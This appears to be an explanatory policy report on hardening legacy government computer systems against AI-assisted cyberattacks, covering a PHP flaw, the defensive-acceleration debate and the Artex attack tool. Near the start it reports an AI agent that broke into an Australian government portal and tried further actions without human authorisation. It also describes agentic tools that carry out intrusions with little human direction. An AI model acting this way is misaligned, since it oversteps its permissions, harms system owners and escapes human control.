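# Hardening old government computer systems to reduce harm from AI misuse

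## What is hardening, and how could it reduce harm from AI misuse?

Hardening means making an existing computer system more difficult to break into. An administrator can install the maker's fixes, take the system off the public internet, tighten the rules on who may log in, or cut the system off from the rest of the network. Modernisation is a bigger job because it replaces or rebuilds the system. Governments were doing both long before AI became a concern.

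AI has added a new reason to harden old government computer systems. AI models can help people break into computers, and one response is to restrict the models. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, ban the accounts of people who misuse it, release it to vetted customers first, or not release it at all. Some policy writers think it would do more good to secure the computers under attack. In their view, AI mostly lets attackers use old, well-documented weaknesses faster. Old government systems have many such weaknesses, so repairing them would leave fewer for attackers to find with AI.

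The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts malicious use of AI into four kinds: scams and other criminal content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. Hardening a tax office's servers does not stop phone scams that use faked voices. The argument for hardening concerns one part of the cyberattack problem, in which someone uses AI to break into a computer that a ministry, council or hospital runs, and then steals data, locks files for ransom or stops a service.

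Some intrusions by AI involve no malicious person. *AI agents are raising the stakes for Australia's legacy IT* (Abu Barkat ullah, Information Age, early October 2026) discusses an AI agent operated by OpenAI that got into an Australian government portal holding Medicare statistics. According to Australia's signals agency, the agent found the vulnerabilities itself and tried further actions without human authorisation. This was an accident, not misuse in the ordinary sense, but repairing the portal beforehand would have protected it against both.

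### The life of one vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to break in. One example is a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites by some estimates. Much of what follows about it comes from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a post by the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays several of the language's developers.

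PHP gives each request a fixed amount of memory. If a request ran out at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run their own code on the server. In one common set-up, the attack needed no password and worked before any of the website's own code had run.

A developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024, while fixing a different one found by an outside audit. At the time, nobody could demonstrate a working attack, and each possible fix had a drawback. One might break older programs, another might create a new way to crash servers, and a third would force many independent extension writers to make changes. The security team made decisions by consensus, and few of its members knew that part of the code, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

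On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an AI-assisted audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later a Calif researcher reported that an outsider could run code on a server through the same underlying problem, and OpenAI independently reported that root cause on the same day. The developers then made the repair their top priority and needed another ten weeks to finish it.

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the CVE numbers (identifiers given to published vulnerabilities) for the flaw, CVE-2026-109618, and a related flaw began to circulate online. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a software distributor with advance access to the patch then released it early. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Releasing one early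 helps attackers, because anyone who compares the program before and after the change can see where the flaw was.

The official patch came out on 21 October, and server operators then had to install it. The time to patch runs from when a fix or alert becomes available until the fix is installed on every affected machine. Greig cites a count by the scanning service VirusTotal of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, though these may include machines that were not open to attack. At least 758,000 of the addresses, about 15%, showed versions that the project no longer maintained and for which it released no patch. Researchers at Cisco estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might not get a patch.

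Exploitation followed within days. On 23 October the Dutch cyber security centre was checking reports from abroad of the first successful hacks, but had not yet seen signs of abuse on Dutch sites (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Cyber security centre warns PHP hacking situation could worsen*). The first solid confirmation came on 27 October, when Jones (2026) reported in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that decoy servers belonging to the company Perplexity had recorded an attacker running code. Jones also noted that security researchers had been criticised because their earlier warnings were slow to come true. A day later, Corvin (2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls, targets in four countries and a breach of a network linked to the US government in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

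The October patch turned out to be incomplete, and on 19 November the project released a second round of patches, described in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026). An agency that had installed the October patch had to patch its systems again.

About two years passed between the first signs and the patch, and no government administrator could have shortened that time. Hardening can shorten the period that began on 21 October. The first confirmed attack came six days into that period.

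### Known vulnerabilities, zero-days and stolen passwords

A known vulnerability is one that someone has published, usually with a fix and a CVE number. The United States keeps a catalogue of known vulnerabilities that attackers have definitely used. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers use before its maker has released a fix. The PHP flaw came close to being a zero-day. For most of a day, its CVE number was public and attack code was circulating, but there was no official patch. The Foundation looked at several samples of the code and found none that worked. If one had worked, every PHP server in the world would have faced a zero-day.

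Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) explain in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that risk usually rises once a vulnerability becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to write exploits for it. Publishing a flaw helps only if people install the fix. Zero-days have no fix to install, but keeping a system off the internet or isolating it still helps. So if AI gave attackers many new zero-days, patching would lose some of its value, while isolation would keep most of it.

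An attacker who has stolen or guessed a clerk's password can log in as the clerk without exploiting any flaw in the software. The PHP flaws, by contrast, in theory let an attacker control a web server without a password, as ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) noted. A government could install every patch on the day of release and still lose its files to one well-written phishing email. Hardening therefore also includes asking for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, and closing accounts that nobody uses.

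### Legacy systems, and why some cannot take a patch

A legacy system is a system still in use although it is out of support, hard to change or understood by few people. Age alone does not settle it. The British government's *Updated Definition of Legacy IT* (2026) turns on whether continued use creates a "persistent, unacceptable burden or risk", and any one of seven conditions is enough:

- the maker no longer supports the system
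- the contracts needed to run it have lapsed
- too few staff know how to maintain it
- it cannot meet the needs of its users or the organisation
- the hardware is failing or too small
- it falls below minimum security standards
- it relies on another system that is itself legacy

Under the last of these, a website built last year can count as legacy because it runs on a forty-year-old database. Earlier British guidance, *Commercial and supplier management approach to mitigating and preventing legacy IT*, focused more on whether the product itself was at the end of its life, out of support, impossible to update, too costly or too risky. Counts of legacy systems made under different definitions are therefore hard to compare, even within one country.

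Some legacy systems can never be patched because their makers have stopped writing fixes for them. For example, CERT-EU's October advisory, *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026), warned that the flaws could affect every version from PHP 5, released in 2004, onwards, but the PHP project patched only version 8.2 and later. An agency on an older version first has to move to a newer one, and its own programs may not run there until somebody rewrites them. If the person who wrote them has retired, an update that would otherwise take half an hour becomes a software project.

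Agencies can patch other systems, but not immediately. Souppaya and Scarfone list several reasons for the delay. An agency may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, or update other software that works with the patched program. A manufacturer of safety-critical equipment may insist on certifying each update, and an agency that installs one without certification can void its warranty. A US federal body may also be legally required to use encryption software that has passed an official validation, which the newest version may not have passed yet. Attackers can exploit the flaw until the patch is installed.

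### Four remedies

Souppaya and Scarfone point out that an organisation that uses software accepts its risks by default until it acts. It can act in four ways.

The usual way to harden a system is to patch it. Shortly before the PHP release, CERT-EU, which looks after the security of the European Union's institutions, advised organisations to find every application that used PHP and prepare to patch immediately. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that only a patch, or an upgrade to a version without the flaw, removes a vulnerability completely while preserving everything the system did before. But patching can break a system. Testing the patch first lowers that risk but gives attackers more time. Even after a patch is installed, the flaw can return if someone restores an unpatched copy from a backup.

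A quicker remedy is to take the system off the internet. On 21 October the Dutch state shut off DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services, along with the government portal MijnOverheid and the parliament's website (Gore-Langton, *Government websites taken offline over hacking vulnerabilities*, 2026). The national cyber security centre also replaced its own site with a short notice (NCSC-NL, *Our website is temporarily unavailable*). By that evening sites were gradually coming back (Nieuws.nl, *Websites komen geleidelijk weer online, ziet cybersecuritycentrum*, 2026). Disconnecting a system works even when no patch exists, and it causes little disruption if it lasts a few hours. If it lasts a few months, citizens lose the service for that time, unless only staff needed it.

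When a system has to keep running and cannot be patched, its owner can isolate it or put extra controls around it. *Legacy IT management*, Australia's advice to its agencies, recommends separating such systems from the rest of the network, requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping good logs, removing features that nobody needs, and switching the system on only at set times. These measures leave the vulnerability in place, but fewer people can reach it, and an attacker who does get in finds it harder to move on to other machines. Australia presents them as temporary measures.

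The last option is to replace the system, which is modernisation rather than hardening. The British guidance *Managing legacy technology* lists several routes: retire the system, buy a substitute, adapt it to a new platform, or move it unchanged to new machines. Moving it unchanged solves the problem of failing hardware but leaves the old program's vulnerabilities in place. According to Information Age, a 2025 government review identified eleven critical US federal systems, some as much as 60 years old, in areas such as tax processing and health care. For systems like those, replacement is the lasting solution, but also the slowest and most expensive.

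### The argument in five steps

The case for spending on government systems before restricting AI models runs like this:

1. AI mainly speeds up attacks on old weaknesses.
2. Governments have many such weaknesses.
3. Money and rules can get them fixed.
4. The fixes come in time to matter.
5. Each unit of money or effort spent this way prevents more harm than the same unit spent on model restrictions.

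Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the growing danger from cyberattacks on vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, not on new methods of attack, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. PHP fits this explanation only in part. The code was old, but nobody had shown how to attack it until August 2026, when AI-assisted auditors did so after less than two weeks of work. They were working for the defence, but an attacker with similar tools would have had a zero-day.

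PHP's experience also suggests that money alone may not be enough to get things fixed. Money did help, and the Foundation says it could not otherwise have put several people on the repair full time. But the two-year delay came as much from a committee that could not choose between imperfect options as from a lack of money. Government departments also make decisions by committee, so they could face similar delays.

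The comparison between hardening and model restrictions will be the hardest part to test, because nobody can count the break-ins that did not happen. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that attackers use AI, but could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. Without knowing that, it is hard to estimate how much harm either policy prevents.

People who accept some or all of these steps can still favor quite different policies. The weak claim is that governments should harden their systems as well as restrict models. It mostly depends on the repairs being possible and worth their cost. Attackers exploited unpatched systems before AI and would keep doing so without it, so the weak claim could hold even if AI matters less than the claim's proponents think.

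The strong claim, that governments should harden their systems instead of restricting models, requires all five steps and more. Even if hardening prevented more harm per euro, it could still leave some harm that only restrictions would stop, such as an intrusion through a zero-day. Restrictions also protect more than public servers, since AI companies can use refusals and account bans against fraudsters and would-be poisoners too. The strong claim is therefore easier to defend if it covers only restrictions on cyber abilities. The two policies also draw on different budgets. The treasury pays for new servers, while AI companies and their customers bear most of the cost of restrictions.

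Two points support the strong claim. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers can download capable open-weight models and run them on their own machines, where no company can refuse a request or close an account. They also warn that broad restrictions can hold back defenders, who need many of the same abilities as attackers. In the PHP audit, for example, a model that refused to look for ways into a web server would have been no use to the people who found and reported the flaw.

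## Who argues for strengthening defences first, and on what grounds?

Defensive acceleration is the policy of developing and adopting protective technology faster than harmful uses spread. Its supporters otherwise differ widely. Some favour it because they distrust governments, and others because they want governments to spend more. Some would drop restrictions on AI models, while others would use them to gain time. Most write about infrastructure, open-source software or society as a whole, and treat government systems as one case among several.

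### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version d/acc. The "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive (Buterin, *d/acc*, 2025). He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, and to prefer those that do not give a central authority more power.

His argument is political. He thinks free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, and when it is hard, he expects constant conflict and then rule by the strongest. In his view, slowing technology down does not help for long, because it delays the benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. Central control does not solve the problem either, since the centre may be the source of the danger. He therefore favours faster progress on defence.

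The objection Buterin found most compelling was the AI safety community's argument that if very powerful AI is three years away, there is no time to build all these defences, and someone also has to slow the dangerous work. He responded with two measures that would allow more time for defence in that case. One is legal liability, mainly for users of AI but also for the companies that build or offer it. The other is a worldwide ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He calls both "temporary stopgaps", because he expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

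He also suggests making owners liable for any equipment that an AI hacks on its way to causing a catastrophe. Under such a law, a ministry that left an unpatched server online might owe damages. This is the closest d/acc comes to hardening old government systems, although taxpayers would pay the ministry's damages.

Much of the rest of d/acc fits old systems less well. In May 2026 Buterin argued that AI-assisted formal verification would become one of the most important tools in cybersecurity (Inabinet, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*). Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. That suits new software, but many old government programs have no usable specification to check them against.

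### Adaptation, and the time it takes

Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, use "adaptation" for policies that reduce the harm from an AI ability once it has spread, rather than policies that change what AI can do or who can get it. They describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which a society identifies the risks, weighs possible responses, carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked. A society that can keep doing this is resilient. By this standard, a ministry that runs one big patching campaign and then stops has not adapted.

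Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI, so they do not support strengthening defences instead of limiting AI. They also acknowledge that the adaptation loop is especially hard to run for AI, because the technology changes quickly and its use can lead to harm indirectly.

The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes a further tension within resilience, between coping by preserving a system as it is and adapting by changing it. Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to harden an old system or replace it. There is little evidence on what works in either case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats resilience as an additional layer alongside technical safeguards, and calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

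Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks how long a society has to adapt. In her 2025 post *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she says she thinks it is unrealistic and too authoritarian for governments to try to keep dangerous AI from spreading. People in AI safety circles often argue that governments must do this because advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and enough people would want to do so.

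Helen Toner's alternative rests on what she calls adaptation buffers. A new AI ability is usually expensive when it first appears, and later becomes cheap and common. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Helen Toner* summarises her view that society should use the time in between, the buffer, to prepare. The buffer exists even without restrictions, because it comes from the cost of being first. For a hardening programme, the end of the buffer is in effect a deadline, but its date is unknown.

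### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to saying that defence should replace restrictions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will behave like earlier powerful technologies, not like a humanlike being that might take over. They offer this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They conclude that resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic risk, and that drastic measures aimed at superintelligent AI would make matters much worse.

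A summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) lists four kinds of resilience measure in the essay. One kind is steps that help however AI develops, and patching a tax database is an example. The summary also reports that the two authors think trying to stop AI from spreading is infeasible and probably counterproductive.

In their 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was partly enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and software has no such physical bottleneck. Nonproliferation is also brittle because it depends on one chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads protection across many defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments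 tend to underinvest in resilience and may later have to use harsher and less effective measures as a result.

They set a high bar for what they call extraordinary interventions. Stephen Downes, commenting on the essay, lists three features of such interventions: they act on anticipated harm, limit people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes. Requiring agencies to patch vulnerabilities already under attack does none of these things, while banning the release of a new model probably does at least the first two.

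Downes also says the main objection to their approach is that resilience needs action and money from far more actors than nonproliferation does. A government can convene the handful of companies with the strongest models, but not every council, clinic and school that runs a server.

The International Center for Law & Economics goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, it argues that as models multiply, whether the systems in use can withstand misuse matters more than whether adversaries can get computing power. It expects AI security to end up resembling fraud prevention, and warns that overemphasizing nonproliferation could weaken American security.

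### Differential access

The term "differential access" comes from a 2025 report by Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, then colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explained it again in *Beyond Glasswing* because they thought companies had taken up only half of the idea. The "differential" is the gap between what attackers and defenders can do with AI. It can be widened by keeping dangerous abilities from attackers or by getting useful ones to defenders. AI companies had begun to give their strongest models to selected partners first, which helps keep dangerous abilities from attackers but does little for defenders such as a hospital with two IT staff.

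Ee and Kraprayoon compare this early access to a quarantine, which gives defenders a head start that helps only if they use it. They cite China's experience with Covid-19 as a warning. Lockdowns kept the virus out for about two years, but China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few vulnerable old people took them. When the controls ended, a large wave of deaths followed.

They conclude that managed access can complement the work of equipping defenders but is "not a substitute" for it. They also admit that managed access delays useful products, makes it harder for outsiders to check companies' claims, and creates a divide between organisations that have the best AI and those that do not.

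To use the head start, they want a government-backed programme that does three jobs:

- **Triage:** decide whom to help first, either by reach (cloud and security firms with many customers) or by consequence (water, power, transport and communications).
- **Translation:** turn a general model into a tool that works in a particular setting. The US health research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch vulnerabilities in hospitals, and one team is building a simulated hospital to test them in.
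- **Distribution:** send engineers to work inside organisations that could not install the tools themselves.

The case for public money is that security vendors have little reason to build products for a small and fragmented group of customers.

They estimate that open-weight models trail the best models by about eight months. An agency can patch or isolate a server in that time, but will rarely replace a benefits system. So if restrictions provide only months, agencies can use most of that time for hardening, but modernisation will mostly have to happen afterwards.

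### The American policy papers of 2026

Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), that the "only long-term solution is to invest in defense". They consider blocking models a temporary measure at best, because other developers soon catch up, some of them with open-weight models. They were criticising policies like the export restrictions that the US government put on two Anthropic models in June 2026 and lifted before the end of the month.

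Ji and Lohn think this work is the government's responsibility. The US government had cut the resources of CISA, its civilian cybersecurity agency, and AI companies had partly filled the gap. But companies can help mostly by finding flaws and writing patches, and it is harder to check that a patch works and install it on fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously. Ji and Lohn want leaders to measure how exposed their systems are, test them under attack and shorten recovery times.

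The policy group Aspen Digital (2026) reaches a similar view and is more hostile to restrictions. It argues that finding vulnerabilities is no longer the bottleneck. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, and several had asked the company to slow down. That count came less than two months after Anthropic announced the model, so it probably overstates the eventual backlog, but the requests to slow down support Aspen Digital's argument.

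Aspen Digital wants policy to shift from limiting AI models to fixing vulnerabilities and supplying defenders. It adds that giving people AI tools without training them to check the output would just produce noise. Restrictions on models hindered defenders after a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Commercial models refused to help with parts of the investigation, so staff had to use an open-weight model.

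In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the think tank CSIS urges organisations to harden their systems within months and also supports the administration's plan for a review of up to 30 days before companies release powerful new models. It does not treat the review as a stopgap, because the review should also look for biological and nuclear weapons abilities, and hardening computer systems would not contain those threats.

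The Internet Governance Project (2026) rejects both the review and most of the government's role in defence. It points to an earlier federal scheme for sharing threat data automatically, which had lost 65% of its participants since 2020 and had only 18 federal and 87 non-federal members in 2024. It argues that companies should give network operators broad access to strong AI tools, and that operators will use them because they have an overwhelming interest in protecting their own networks.

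### Different budgets and laws

All of these writers want stronger defences, but a finance ministry would get very different bills from them.

| | Limits on models | Public money | Laws and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | Stopgap | Open-source protective technology, without central planning | Liability, including for owners of hacked equipment |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Only past a high bar | Resilience across many institutions | Mostly ordinary regulation |
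| Ee and Kraprayoon | Useful for buying time | Tools and engineers for hospitals, utilities and ports | Government commitments to buy tools that work |
| Ji and Lohn | Temporary at best | Exposure checks, testing and recovery | A long-term national strategy |
| Aspen Digital | Shift away from them | Tool catalogue, training and checking of results | A council to distribute AI defences |
| CSIS | Review before release | Open-source projects, small firms and local utilities | Required or strongly encouraged network checks |
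| Internet Governance Project | None before release | Little | No federal clearinghouse |

If restrictions delay attackers, a government has to fund hardening during the delay, or it will bear the burdens of the restrictions for little benefit. If restrictions do not work, it can skip the model-testing office but must assume that attackers already have the tools.

### Eighteen arguments about attack and defence

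Most of these proposals rest on the assumption that better defensive technology leads to better defence. Scholars of war and cybersecurity study a related question, the offence-defence balance, which compares how much attackers and defenders must invest to win. Before his CyberScoop piece, Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from the literature in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

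These favour the defender:

- Defenders design the networks on which the contest takes place.
- They can limit the damage in advance, for example with backups or paper ballots.
- They can watch what happens on their own networks.
- They can use as much computing power as they can afford, while an intruder has to stay small to stay hidden.
- An attacker usually has to get through several layers of protection.
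- Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn.
- Attacks take time to prepare.
- Attackers risk retaliation or arrest.
- Most societies treat attacks as illegitimate.

These favour the attacker:

- One successful campaign is often enough.
- Attackers choose whom to strike.
- They choose when.
- They choose the goal, while defenders have to guard against theft, sabotage and extortion at once.
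- Targets are easy to find, because they have to be reachable to offer a service.
- Defenders have to keep their systems running and usable.
- Defenders have more bureaucracy.
- Developers repeat the same weakness in many products.
- Many systems depend on one component or supplier.

Lohn examined how AI might affect attackers and defenders and found no single answer. For example, AI could speed up both, but that helps attackers more wherever defenders have to wait for an approval.

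He also gives the example of a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a weaker attacking AI finds only a thousand. The attacker may still get in if even one of its thousand is not among the million. If both sides search at random and defenders have fixed 99.9% of all weaknesses, the chance that they have fixed all of the attacker's thousand is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves the attacker a 63% chance of finding a gap. If defenders have fixed 99.99%, the attacker's chance falls to about 10%.

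Lohn notes that the result changes if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does, because the attacker then has nothing left to exploit. Real attacks may also need several weaknesses in a row. Known vulnerabilities are close to this better case for defenders, since both sides can read the same published list. An agency that installed every patch would leave nothing on the list to exploit, but one that installed 90% of them would leave an attacker who tried ten vulnerabilities at random with about a 65% chance of success.

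### The trailing edge

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the debate over whether AI favours attack or defence overlooks most organisations. The answer matters to a company like Google, which invests heavily and can change its systems quickly, but much less to what they call trailing-edge organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor login.

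Many such organisations have got away with this because attackers had better targets. Break-ins took work by skilled people, who were scarce and sometimes feared arrest. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken all three limits by doing more of the work, letting less skilled people attack, and removing some of the clues that investigators use to identify culprits. Attacks on small, unremarkable targets would then be worth the effort. AI also helps attackers turn a published vulnerability into an exploit sooner, so an organisation that catches up with today's good practice may still be too slow.

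Their main case is Equifax, an American credit agency. In March 2017 it received a warning about a flaw in widely used web software, and its staff patched the systems they knew about within days. They missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through it in May, stayed unnoticed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had advised Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory, and the company had the money to do so.

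This weakens the case for defensive acceleration because the missing step is adoption. Murphy and Stone expect AI to help defenders write patches, but slow patch-writing is seldom why their systems are vulnerable. An AI that lists every machine on a network might well have found Equifax's forgotten server, but networks differ, and someone has to connect the tool to each one and act on its reports.

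### Why public bodies often lag

Murphy and Stone write mainly about companies, but their analysis also applies to many public bodies. They say leading organisations both take cyber risk seriously and are able to change their systems. Public bodies often struggle to change theirs. Ee and Kraprayoon note that hospitals, utilities and port authorities have to compete for security staff with banks that pay more, while running legacy systems under tight operating constraints.

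Bureaucracy also puts defenders at a disadvantage. Lohn says that buying a security tool, hiring a specialist or wiping an infected machine can each require an approval. Attackers don't need these approvals. Murphy and Stone attribute the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds sensitive records on federal employees, partly to weak management and internal politics.

Public bodies may also have less reason to secure their systems, since much of the harm from a breach falls on other people. The WannaCry ransomware badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Patients bore part of the harm, and most of them could not switch to another health service.

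Some parts of government have strong cyber capabilities. Lohn points out that national governments also warn others of attacks, test networks and sometimes break into rivals' systems to disrupt an operation. The same country can have an excellent signals intelligence agency and a land registry that has gone months without security updates.

### Replies to the trailing-edge argument

One reply is that organisations that lag behind can still benefit from their suppliers' security work. If a large supplier uses AI to fix its product, every customer who installs the update benefits, and cloud suppliers can install it themselves. Murphy and Stone accept this, and it is a good reason for an agency to use common, well-supported products. But it does little for custom programs that only one ministry runs. Fixes may also reach customers further down the supply chain late or not at all. After the Heartbleed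 flaw of 2014, some owners of industrial equipment waited weeks for the manufacturer to pass on a simple fix, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got one.

Lohn suggests that if expert-level AI becomes widely available, a small organisation could protect itself as well as a large one does today. It might even be the harder target, because it has fewer systems to attack. Murphy and Stone were less optimistic in August 2025, partly because AI was then much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code. That part of their argument has probably weakened the most since then. Aspen Digital cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling in a matter of months. But the need for somebody to install the tools and take responsibility for them has not fallen as quickly as AI has improved.

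Some delays can be fixed without AI. Lohn suggests approving a whole product line in advance, so that each new version does not need its own review, and letting staff make urgent decisions without asking their superiors. Murphy and Stone want one senior person to have the authority to put security ahead of other priorities. These changes cost little, although faster approval lets more bad updates through.

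The Internet Governance Project's trust in operators' self-interest is harder to defend. Equifax had strong commercial reasons to protect its data and still did not carry out its audit's recommendations. Murphy and Stone would let people sue a company after a breach if it had neglected reasonable security, and would subsidise audits for small firms. Lawsuits are a weaker threat to a public body, which pays damages from public money, so direct funding and enforced rules matter more for governments.

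Partial hardening can also divert attacks. If a government secures only its richest agencies, criminals who just want a ransom can attack poorer ones instead. Helping the weakest agencies first would leave fewer easy targets, but it may conflict with Ee and Kraprayoon's advice to start where a break-in would do the most damage.

The trailing-edge argument therefore supports public spending on organisations that lag behind, and also gives a reason to keep restrictions while they catch up. The strength of that reason depends on how long they take. Equifax had spent two years on a security modernisation plan and still had not finished it when attackers broke in.

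## Does AI mainly speed up attacks on old weaknesses?

The answer is mostly yes for the attacks that officials could see in late 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI, but it had found nothing new in the weaknesses that the attackers exploited (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026).

Much of the rise came from agentic attack tools, in which an AI model plans and carries out an intrusion with little human direction. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers originally meant these tools for red teaming, in which friendly hackers test an organisation's defences. Attackers now combine them with cheap open-weight models, or with commercial models they access through illegal resellers.

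The tools give a typical attacker more labour, but the NCSC did not think they gave any new ability. An AI agent works faster than a person, searches exhaustively, adjusts as soon as an attempt fails, and costs little to run against many targets at once. An access key that an administrator forgot to delete might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. Murphy and Stone had predicted something close to this for trailing-edge organisations.

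The agency also said the tools are noisy, so defenders can easily detect them, although later ones might be quieter. It said good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

That evidence is strong for the attacks it covers, but the NCSC only hears about attacks that somebody has noticed, which biases the sample towards noisy attacks on old weaknesses. A careful intruder with a zero-day may go undetected for months. "Nearly everything" is also a judgement, not a measured share.

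In September the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had by then issued patches at record rates for months, but officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC's annual review on 3 November, which Martin also covered, repeated the point about attacks. Three weeks later the agency reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements are compatible if attackers were using AI more often but had not yet turned most of the newly found flaws into attacks. The review also said that even hackers linked to foreign states often exploited vulnerabilities that already had patches.

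### Artex and the European Commission

Artex was the tool that drew the most attention. The Chinese security engineer who developed it put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026, and criminals and state-sponsored groups were soon using it. Artex can turn any large language model into a hacking tool, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The FBI said that some intrusions took under three hours from initial targeting to high-level access, and that people with minimal technical skill could attack several targets at once.

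Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the FBI's examples. In South Korea, criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised a cloud backup service and then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of its customers.

The developer denied responsibility for these crimes and took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version kept spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and hired testers.

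The European Commission, the EU's executive, was one of the public bodies attacked. It detected the first signs on 22 October and confirmed the attack on 19 November. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Politico reported that CERT-EU had identified Artex as the AI tool used, but the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, spoke only of an "AI-generated cyber campaign". He said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and did not know of any ransom demand.

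Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's own response to the attack. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Regnier as saying that the Commission had taken several applications down as a precaution and had since restored most of them.

An October attack was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026). The report confirms that attackers use AI against large public bodies, but the official, Regnier, did not elaborate on the attack. Without knowing how the attackers got in, outsiders cannot tell whether a patch would have stopped them. The first signs of the attack came one day after the official PHP patch, but the timing alone does not show that the two are connected.

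On 5 December the FBI widened its warning in a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The FBI now called Artex one example of a broader shift, with government and law enforcement among the targets since at least October. It urged particular care from organisations with internet-facing applications, self-service portals and links to suppliers' systems, as most ministries have. ThreatRoundup adds that people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI named no victims and gave no count of incidents.

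Some of the public alarm went beyond the evidence. In mid-November, just as the first FBI alert came out, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several banks. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking them to the tool.

### Weaknesses that no patch removes

*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes a widespread attack in February 2026. An attacker with little skill launched it using several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly got into devices with login details stolen in past incidents. The devices had weak passwords and no second login factor switched on.

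These weaknesses are old, and AI did speed up the attack, but no patch would have stopped it. People making the policy argument tend to treat old weaknesses as if they were all unpatched software.

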